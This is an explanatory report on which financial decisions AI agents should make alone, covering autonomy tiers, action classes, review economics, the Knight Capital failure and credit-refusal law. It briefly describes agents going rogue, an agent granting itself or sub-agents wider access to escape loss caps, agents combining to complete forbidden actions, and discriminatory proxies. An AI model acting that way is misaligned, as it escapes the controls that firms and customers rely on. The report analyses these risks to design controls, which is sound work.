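# Which financial decisions AI agents should not make alone

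## What changes when a financial firm lets an AI agent act?

Banks, lenders, brokers and payment firms have used software to judge customers and transactions for decades. AI agents are newer. Developers usually build them around a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent pursues a goal through several steps and can use software tools to take actions. Financial firms have begun to let agents change customer files, send letters, freeze accounts and release payments. Each firm that does so has to settle which of these actions a person must still decide on.

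Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides financial automation into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) and distinguishes them more by how much of the work they automate than by how sophisticated their models are. Earlier systems carried out a rule or made a prediction, while agents can take over the series of tasks around the prediction.

### One loan application, three kinds of software

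Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for $20,000 to buy a van.

A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and estimates the chance that the borrower will default, say 6%. The bank decides how to use that estimate. A loan officer may read it alongside the rest of the file, or the bank may connect it to a rule that automatically rejects everyone above 5%. With that rule, software refuses the loan even though no AI agent is involved.

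A chatbot produces text. It can tell the electrician which tax returns to send, or summarize forty pages of bank statements for the loan officer. Its answers can be wrong, and people who rely on them can be harmed, but an answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

An agent is given a goal, such as reaching a decision on the application, and a set of tools. It pulls the credit report, compares the tax returns with the income on the form, emails the applicant about a mismatch, reruns the scoring model on the corrected figure and fills in the bank's records. With the right credentials, it can also issue the refusal or pay out the $20,000. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their use of tools that "can change state in the world".

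Agents also make different kinds of errors from scoring models. A scoring model goes wrong in its predictions, which the bank can check against actual defaults. An agent can open the wrong person's file, misread a tax return or write to an old address, and each later step builds on the mistake. It may also handle the same application differently the second time, because the underlying models are not deterministic, so Hsu and colleagues want testers to run each task repeatedly.

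Definitions of agentic AI differ. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines it as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A strict reading of that definition excludes an agent that needs approval at every step, even if it has the same tools. Independence is a matter of degree, so a scale describes it better than a definition.

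### Five tiers of autonomy

In September 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed a scale that assigns an AI agent to a tier based on what it does and who or what takes over when it cannot continue. They adapted the tiers from those that engineers use for self-driving cars. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, the US regulator of national banks, and the work comes out of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

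| Tier | What the agent does | Example | Who or what takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests; a person does the actual task | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call, and the analyst publishes it under their own name | Nobody needs to: the person is already the operator |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | A relationship manager has a tool draft an email about a fee change, then edits and sends it | The person, who never stopped being in charge |
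| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action | A loan agent pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, pausing before each entry in the bank's systems | The person, continuously |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits and calls for help when unsure or when a defined warning sign appears | An agent watching for market abuse closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and passes on unknown patterns | The person, once the agent hands the case over |
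| T4 | Acts within set limits without prior approval; software blocks anything outside them | A card-fraud system approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds | The system itself, by falling back to a tested safe state; a person hears afterwards |

A deployment gets the label U, for "unprofiled", when nobody has specified its limits or its fallback. The firm then has to fix the deployment, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

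Card issuers have let software decline purchases for years, as in the T4 example, so full autonomy is not new in finance when the task is narrow. But a system that makes one quick yes-or-no choice hardly counts as an agent in the sense used above. A system with T4 freedom and the loan agent's range of tools is the harder case.

A firm can use the same model at any of the five tiers. Suppose the model misreads one kind of tax form and mistakes a tradesman's profit for his total sales. At T0 the mistake appears in a draft memo, where the loan officer may catch it. At T1 it reaches one email, and at T2 one field on a screen that someone must approve. At T3 the agent finishes the case unless something triggers a request for help, and a confident misreading doesn't trigger one. At T4 every tradesman who sends in that form gets the same wrong answer until someone looks at the results. This is a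 correlated error, a single fault that causes the same mistake in many cases at once. From T3 up, the agent decides most cases, because its choice takes effect unless someone steps in.

A tier therefore describes a deployment, which is the model as one firm has set it up, with particular tools, permissions, surroundings and a named owner. An agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials, and a vendor's certificate cannot show which one a bank is running. The tier can also change over time. Hsu and colleagues point out that a model update, a new tool or wider permissions can turn a bounded deployment into an unbounded one without an explicit decision by the firm.

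Risk does not rise evenly from T0 to T4. T3 is weakest at the handover, when a person who has not been following the case must suddenly take charge of it. A T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an inattentive supervisor. The safety of T2 depends on whether people actually review the actions they approve. The tier also doesn't specify what kind of action the agent may take, which matters at least as much.

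The scale is a working draft that no regulator has adopted. Hsu and colleagues still list it as an open research question whether two reviewers would put the same agent on the same tier. The scale is more useful than the word "autonomous" because a firm using it has to say who takes over.

### Who answers for the agent

A regulated firm needs permission from a public authority to do business. The authority sets conditions, inspects the firm's work, and can fine it, order it to stop an activity or, as a last resort, take away its licence. The firm must meet those conditions whatever tools it uses. An agent has no licence or money of its own, so any penalty falls on the firm and sometimes on its managers. A bank whose agent unlawfully refuses the electrician's loan cannot escape responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the model. Firms must also explain some decisions. A US lender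 that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, whether a loan officer, a scoring model or an agent made the decision.

In June 2026 the FSB consulted on "sound practices" for AI in finance. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", and it proposed human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a threshold. The comparison with employees fits in one respect, because an employer generally answers for what its staff do at work. The final report, published in October, contains 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). They are not binding. In its slides, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB offers them as a reference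 for boards and senior managers and says it does not intend to set an international standard.

For years, US federal agencies have published guidance on model risk, which covers how a bank should test and monitor the mathematical models it relies on. The April 2026 version excludes generative and agentic AI and refers banks to their broader risk-management practices. Hsu and colleagues grant that this gives banks flexibility but say it has left a vacuum in what supervisors expect. Banks now have less guidance on how to check an agent, but they are still responsible for what it does.

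Financial firms are less likely than their regulators to say that the firm should be primarily responsible when AI is involved. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, which was their most common answer, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. In December 2026, regulators were examining how banks assign liability for AI agents in their contracts and policies, and whether they do so unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

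### Five decisions, and who pays for a mistake

How much a firm can safely delegate to an AI agent depends on the decision. Five decisions cover most cases, and each can go wrong in either direction.

Credit refusal comes first because the electrician has already faced it. US law calls refusing credit, or worsening a customer's credit terms, an adverse action. If the refusal is wrong, the applicant goes without the van or pays a higher rate elsewhere. A wrong approval loses the lender its money and can leave the borrower with a debt he cannot afford.

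A bank that suspects fraud can hold a transaction, temporarily freeze the account or close it. If the suspicion is mistaken, a customer may be unable to pay rent or buy food. If the suspicion is correct and the bank doesn't act, a thief empties the account or uses it to collect money from victims at other banks.

A suspicious-activity report (SAR) is a confidential report to the authorities that a customer or transaction may be linked to crime. An unfounded report wastes investigators' time and puts an innocent person under suspicion without their knowledge, so they cannot respond. If a firm fails to file a report it should have filed, a crime can go undiscovered and the firm can face penalties.

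Bad investment advice to ordinary individuals does damage more slowly. A client who follows advice that is too risky can lose savings needed for retirement. Overly cautious advice leaves the money in cash for twenty years, and clients rarely complain about the growth they missed because they never see it.

If an AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong person or to a fraudster, the money may be impossible to recover, and the customer and the bank have to argue over who bears the loss. If the agent wrongly stops a payment, the customer owes a late fee and the landlord or supplier has to wait for the money.

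### How far agents were in use by late 2026

*How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) placed financial firms among the most aggressive adopters of AI in corporate America. Two weeks later, *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advised treating claims of adoption skeptically, since the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting. Both can be right, but the survey figures need to be read with that missing definition in mind.

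In the broadest survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of responding financial firms were adopting agentic AI, but 29% were only piloting it and 23% had gone further. Adoption was higher among fintechs, the younger technology-based firms, than among traditional institutions (57% compared with 45%). Because the sample included 203 fintechs and only 149 traditional institutions, the 52% figure probably overstates adoption across the industry. The firms responded between October 2025 and January 2026, according to fintechnews.ch, and agents have improved a good deal since.

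Later figures do not show a clear surge in agent adoption. A KPMG survey in June 2026 found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). In the same month, *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls* (Randall, 2026) reported that asset managers and private equity firms planned to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the next year, even as their adoption of agents slowed.

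Survey results also differ on where the agents work. The Cambridge researchers found AI of all kinds concentrated in internal operations. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reported in November on a German survey of 159 decision-makers in banking and insurance, in which advice to private clients ranked first with 37.7%, well above fraud prevention (19.5%) and compliance (16.4%). A technology company that sells outsourcing to banks paid for that survey. An agent "in advice" may do no more than prepare an adviser's notes, and the experts the researchers interviewed wanted qualified staff to keep the final judgement in complex cases.

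Named deployments give firmer evidence, and the agents in daily use mostly produce drafts. At DBS, a Singapore bank, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Each week Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 code changes that agents wrote and people reviewed. BNY, a large US custody bank, has 20,000 employees building agents on an internal platform. Hsu and colleagues collected these examples from announcements by the firms and a supplier, so the figures are evidence of activity but only weak evidence of quality. Barclays passes 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). The same article relays Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, though a bank can use a model without letting an agent act.

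In July 2026, Morgan Stanley was about to test assistants that send reminders and recommendations to its financial advisers, PYMNTS reported, and Goldman Sachs was still developing agents with Anthropic for accounting and vetting new clients. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) described agents taking on roles in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory work next.

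No agent in these public accounts refuses a loan, freezes an account, files a SAR or sends a customer's money on its own authority. Hsu and colleagues set similar limits in their model design for a financial-crime agent. The agent reads case files, drafts a narrative and recommends an outcome at T2. Its prohibited actions include filing a report, closing a case and freezing an account.

Banks have been even stricter with agents they do not control. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reported that by October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside agents' access to customer accounts. They did so because they struggle to tell an agent carrying out a customer's wishes from one that has gone rogue.

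## What makes a decision safe to hand over?

A common answer is to let an agent act alone when the harm it could do has a limit and can be undone, and to involve a person in everything else. Official guidance includes versions of this rule. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, ties an agent's risk to the range of actions it can take, whether they are reversible and how autonomously it works. It recommends human approval for "high-stakes or irreversible actions" but not for every action, because people cannot continuously oversee every agent when a firm runs many. In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB suggested that firms require human approval for large transactions and ban some actions outright.

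In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) treats an agent's capability as only one factor in whether to hand over a decision, alongside the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but a bank also needs to know what the remaining ones will cost.

### Reversible and bounded

An action is reversible if someone can undo it in time, at small cost, and put the affected person back where they were. A bank can lift a mistaken hold with one click, but doing so on Monday is too late if the customer's rent was due the previous Friday. A court might recover a misdirected payment after two years of legal fees, but that is too slow and too expensive to meet the test. And refunding a late fee doesn't give the customer back a flat that the landlord has since let to someone else.

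An action is bounded if its worst total loss has a known and enforced ceiling. That total includes every case the agent handles before anyone notices the error, which firms can easily overlook because their limits often apply to one transaction at a time. UK payment firms, for example, must usually reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, so a thousand claims at the maximum would cost £85 million. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warned that if regulators treated payments by AI agents the same way, firms' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise so many payments so quickly.

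An action can have a limited possible loss without being reversible, or the other way round. If software limits an agent to ten payments of $20 a day, and staff check the account every evening, the firm can lose at most $200 before someone looks, even if it never gets the money back. An agent that sets the interest rate on every savings account can correct each balance later, but the error may affect a million customers first.

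### Three reasons to keep a person

Firms often justify human approval by calling a decision "high-risk". That label can cover three separate problems, and having a person approve each case isn't the right remedy for all of them.

When nobody can undo the harm, the check has to come before the action. A person or a second system with different information can make that check, and sometimes a short delay is enough.

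If an agent's potential losses have no limit, the firm needs to set one. Someone who approves actions one at a time may find each of them reasonable and never see the total. It is more useful to alert a person when the total looks wrong and give them the authority to stop the agent.

The remaining reason is that the law, or the firm's relationship with its customer, may require a person to consider the case and answer for the result. Refunds, loss limits and even a flawless agent would not meet that requirement. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) divides financial work into five layers (retrieve, transform, analyze, recommend and own the decision) and describes the last as the hardest to automate.

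Accountability doesn't always require a person to be involved in each case. The Financial Stability Board holds that firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the monitoring. At US brokers with direct access to the stock market, for example, the chief executive must certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply with the rules, but doesn't approve individual trades. A firm therefore has to establish whether it owes a customer a human decision or only a human who is accountable for the system.

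### Twelve classes of action

The autonomy tiers describe how freely an agent works. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions an agent can take into twelve classes, graded mainly by how reversible they are.

| Class | Kind of action | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Look up transactions, read a case file | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile figures in memory | Not applicable |
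| A3 | Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Suggest an outcome, escalate, set priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write internally | Case notes, tickets, customer-record updates | Reversible |
| A6 | Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer, contact a third party, publish | Hard to reverse |
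| A8 | Transact within bounds | Place a hold, block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment, settle | Irreversible |
| A10 | File with a regulator | File a SAR or currency report, submit a return, attest | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
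| A12 | Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, give credentials to another agent | Amplifying |

Changing permissions (A11) and passing credentials to another agent (A12) are dangerous for a different reason from the payments and filings higher in the table. An agent that can do either may be able to give itself, or a helper, access to the rest of the list. Any cap on its losses then depends on access limits that the agent can change.

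For each deployment, the firm lists the classes of action it permits and prohibits. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts out problem payments. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank. If it attempts a transfer anyway, software blocks and logs the attempt.

The table's grades are a good guide to what a firm can undo in its own systems, but a weaker one to what happens to people outside them. Reading gets no grade because Hsu and colleagues leave data leaks and theft out of scope, although nobody can recall a customer file once it has leaked. Refusing a loan has no class of its own. It combines closing a case (A6) with a letter to the applicant (A7), and neither grade reflects what losing the loan does to the electrician. Investment advice might count as a recommendation (A4), which is fully reversible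 only until the client acts on it.

### Checking the agent's work independently

Some actions are hard to undo but easy to check beforehand. Before paying a supplier, a bank can compare the invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, without relying on anything the agent wrote. But no such record shows whether a 58-year-old should retire early. Sisodia builds this difference in how easily decisions can be checked into a matrix published in October 2026.

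| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Higher consequence, lower reversibility | Human-owned: AI mainly finds and reshapes information and helps with scenarios; people decide | Co-decision: AI may recommend or prepare the action, but a person must sign off and the firm must keep an audit trail |
| Lower consequence, higher reversibility | Assist or experiment: someone checks the output before anyone uses it | Bounded execution: selected actions run automatically, with fixed checks, limits, monitoring and rollback |

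Sisodia's matrix allows an agent to act alone only in the bottom-right cell. Sisodia would automate document summaries and meeting follow-up before decisions such as credit approval, trading, the suitability of investments and the management of a bank's cash. The matrix is a synthesis of other people's research, and Sisodia leaves it to future work to test whether consequence, reversibility and verification predict which deployments are safe.

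Its rows also combine reversibility and severity, which don't always go together. A mistaken $5 refund may be irreversible but trivial, while a freeze on a company's payroll account is serious even if the bank can lift it within the hour. To place such cases, a firm has to quantify both factors.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent takes the wrong action in a share *p* of cases. Each wrong action causes a loss *L*, of which the firm can recover a share *r*. Without review, the average permanent loss per action is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *q* of the mistakes prevents that fraction of the loss. If *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, including the cost of the delay, review pays when

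*q* · *p* · (1 − *r*) · *L* > *c*

Take two invented cases. In both, the reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes and each review costs $4.

| | Card hold | Wire transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*p*) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Loss per error (*L*) | $60 | $50,000 |
| Recoverable share (*r*) | 90% | 10% |
| Average permanent loss per action | $0.30 | $45 |
| Loss that review prevents, per action | $0.18 | $27 |
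| Cost of review (*c*) | $4 | $4 |
| Result | Let it run | Review it |

Only the wire is worth reviewing, even though the agent is fifty times as likely to be wrong about the card hold. A bank that assigned reviewers to its least accurate agents would have them checking card holds instead of wires.

By the same formula, with the wire's error and recovery rates, review is worth its cost for any transfer above about $7,400. This is the kind of limit the FSB proposed. For the $50,000 wire, review stops being worth its cost if the reviewer catches fewer than about 9% of the mistakes, or if the agent makes fewer than one error in about 6,750 transfers. Better agents therefore weaken this argument for human review, but they don't change a duty to give someone a human judgement.

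Reviewers sometimes block correct actions too, and a firm should count that harm as part of *c*. A harder problem is that the bank pays the reviewer, while much of the loss from an agent's mistaken hold falls on the customer. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will review too little.

### One fault, thousands of mistakes

The formula uses averages, and an average error rate of 5% could mean that mistakes are scattered through the year or that one fault produces most of them in a day. Suppose a software update causes the card agent to misread purchases from a large supermarket chain, and it places 300 wrong holds an hour for eight hours before anyone notices. The result is 2,400 errors and, at $60 each, $144,000 of harm. If the bank can remedy 90% of that, $14,400 remains. But the 90% figure is based on an ordinary day at the call centre, and the bank may remedy less if 2,400 stranded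 shoppers phone at once.

Reviewing every hold would still be a poor remedy. Even if every hold during the fault were wrong, each review would cost $4 and prevent only $3.60 of permanent loss. A limit on the total number of holds would work much better. If the agent normally places about 50 holds an hour, the bank could have software stop it at 150. During the fault, the agent would reach that limit in under half an hour and cause at most $9,000 of harm, and one person could then do a single investigation.

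The worst total loss is roughly the number of wrong actions per hour, times the hours until something stops the agent, times the loss from each action. A firm can limit the total by reducing any of the three, but it has to enforce that limit without waiting for someone to suspect a problem. In its consultation, the FSB warned that the risks from agents can "materialize at great speed" and that staff may be unable to intervene quickly, GMA Network reported.

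### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a long run of small trades. The fault lay in its order router, an ordinary program, not an AI agent, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the causes went back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

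In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter stopped the function from sending more orders once the customer's original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

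When the market opened on August 1, orders reaching that server switched Power Peg back on. Without its counter, it kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. After 45 minutes it held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost an average of about $115 per trade.

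Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. Senior staff saw the account filling up at the opening, but their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. The SEC noted that Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, although they gave it a chance to fix the problem in time.

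Staff tried to undo the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the fault worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well. Before a firm calls an action reversible, it should therefore test the reversal, preferably under the conditions in which it would need to use it.

Human approval of the 212 customer orders wouldn't have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also faulted the firm for having no overall capital limit that stopped trading automatically. Knight had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't consider broadly whether its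 other systems could fail in a similar way.

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors who had never dealt with the firm got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. According to CIO Dive, a UK regulator has warned of similar wider harm from AI, saying that as firms and consumers delegate more, risks shift "from harm within a single firm towards ...".

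### Why waiting can be worth money

Knight's trades were dangerous because nothing limited their total. A single irreversible action poses a different problem, which economists first worked out for wilderness land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development when the future benefits of preserving the land are uncertain, and Henry developed the same idea that year. A government that leaves a valley wild can still build a dam if it later finds that the dam would be more useful, but if it builds first and then learns that the valley was worth more, it can't get the valley back. Waiting keeps both choices open, so it has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

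Economists use the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It depends on an uncertain outcome, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn more.

Checking a payment first can be worth the delay, even when paying at once is profitable on average. Suppose a customer asks a bank to wire $50,000 to a new supplier. If the supplier is genuine, the customer will earn $1,000 from the deal. There is a 1% chance that the supplier is a fraudster, in which case the customer permanently loses $45,000. Paying at once is worth $540 on average (99% of $1,000, minus 1% of $45,000), which is better than refusing to pay. But suppose the bank can find out for certain by phoning the supplier tomorrow, and a day's delay costs the customer $40. The bank then pays only if the supplier is genuine, which raises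 the average result by $450, to $990. After the cost of the delay, the customer is still $410 better off than if the bank had paid at once.

If the bank could recall the whole payment tomorrow at no cost, it would lose nothing by paying today. If nobody was going to phone the supplier, waiting a day would cost the bank $40 and leave the risk unchanged. An approval gate works the same way. Sending the wire to a person who sees only what the agent saw adds delay and perhaps a second opinion. Approval helps more when the approver has a phone number to call, or when the pause gives another bank time to reply.

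### Three objections to the rule

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Requiring a person's approval isn't always safe, because the money may leave while an agent waits for permission to hold a suspicious payment. The OECD recognises that costs and benefits can both be irreversible, so irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. The FSB similarly notes that not adopting AI may limit a firm's ability to manage fraud.

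Applying the tests to both choices answers this objection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a $2,000 payment is a scam, and that 90% of the money would be lost for good. Letting the payment go through costs $360 on average. If a wrong hold does $60 of harm, holding the payment costs $48 on average, because there is an 80% chance that the payment is legitimate, and the bank can repair some of that harm. Here the agent should be able to place a short hold by itself, and a person should decide what happens next. A longer hold is harder to justify, because the harm to an innocent customer grows each day while the danger of losing the money may already have passed.

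A second difficulty is that a step may be reversible for the firm but not for the customer. When a bank lifts a wrong hold, its records look as they did before, but the customer may have missed a rent payment, or the electrician may have lost the van to another buyer. The recoverable share in the formula therefore has to describe the customer's position. Suppose the card hold has the same 5% error rate and $4 review, but a wrong hold now blocks a rent payment and causes $400 of harm, of which the bank can repair only 20%. Review then prevents $9.60 of loss per hold, which justifies the $4. The agent performs the same action in both cases, so a bank can't distinguish them with a list of permitted actions. Hsu and colleagues partly allow for this by recording the impact on customers and markets, and the range of people affected, alongside the autonomy tier. A bank would also have to give the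 agent different authority over different payments.

The remaining objection is that some actions are harmless only until someone relies on them. Drafts and recommendations are fully reversible, but if an agent drafts a wire and an employee releases it with one click, the draft may in practice determine where the money goes. Looking at the type of action alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as a lower risk than an assistant that drafts wires for one-click approval, even though the assistant has a person in charge. Several agents can create the same problem without any employee. One retrieves the account details, another prepares the transaction and a third submits it, completing an action that none of them could complete alone.

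A firm should grade the risk of an agent's recommendation by the most harmful action that normally follows from it, unless a person or another system properly checks the recommendation first. The checker needs information the agent didn't supply, enough time to use it, and the power to refuse. For example, if a bank employee sees only the agent's summary and an "approve" button, the bank should treat a payment the agent drafts as if the agent had made it.

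## Must a person make the decision to refuse credit?

No general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a person to make every decision to refuse credit. US law focuses on the reasons a lender gives for refusing. EU law restricts refusals made by software alone and gives applicants the right to have a person intervene. UK law now relies mostly on that right. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for scoring models, because lenders automated many credit decisions long before AI agents existed.

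### Automation before agents

For decades, employees have had little part in deciding whether to approve a $5,000 personal loan or a $20,000 credit card line. Lenders earn so little on each small loan that spending meaningful staff time on an application would wipe out the profit, according to an essay in the newsletter Fintech Takes. Employees mostly handle exceptions and large loans, and the essay argues that agents could free them to spend more time on unusual cases. The essay favours Spinwheel, a company that sells credit data services, but its history of automation doesn't depend on that forecast.

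Mortgages are large enough to cover the cost of human review, but mortgage lenders also rely heavily on software. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) analysed 24.4 million credit decisions made in six states from 2019 to 2023, using the public records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Lenders refused 20.1% of the applications. An automated underwriting system had evaluated about 16.6 million of the applications, roughly two thirds. Two systems, Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's, made between 77.7% and 90.0% of these evaluations each year.

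Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Their systems indicate whether a loan meets their standards, but the lender makes the formal decision. Han's figures therefore measure how much lenders depend on advice from the two companies' systems. They don't show how many applicants software refused without a person's involvement.

In business lending, too, banks now let AI score companies and draft the memos that loan committees read, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

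### United States: reasons, but no right to a person

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age and marital status. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies it through Regulation B. Under the regulation's notice rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who has to ask has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

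The reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach its qualifying score. The rule doesn't require a person to make or review the decision. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary, covers systems that automatically refuse anyone with, for example, a bankruptcy on record, and says the lender must then name the bankruptcy as the reason.

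The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must describe the factors it actually considered, which restricts the software it can use. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this requirement to complex algorithms in Circular 2022-03. The CFPB's archived *Innovation spotlight* states that lenders may not use technology that leaves them unable to give accurate reasons for a refusal.

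The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. It also withdrew a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample refusal forms, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* noted that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". A trade magazine article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a Circular 2026-03 with much the same message as the first withdrawn circular, but it may have confused the two because their numbers are similar. Either way, Regulation B itself requires lenders to give specific and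 accurate reasons.

A larger change concerns discrimination. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law unintentionally by using a neutral-looking practice that shut out a protected group without justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact. On April 22, 2026, the bureau removed the test and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

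The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair-housing groups and others had sued in Washington in May but didn't ask the court to suspend it, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog. Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in October. The Fair Housing Act still matters for mortgages because the Supreme Court has read it to allow disparate-impact claims, a contrast that the plaintiffs in the first suit stress, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026).

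An agent is unlikely to leave evidence of intent. If it learns to treat a postcode or a pattern of employment as a bad sign, it can refuse one group far more often without being told to. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for group membership in this way (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The same month, Better Markets, an advocacy group, criticised the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's AI guidance for ignoring fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

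Some states are adding duties. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show applicants all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

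### European Union: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

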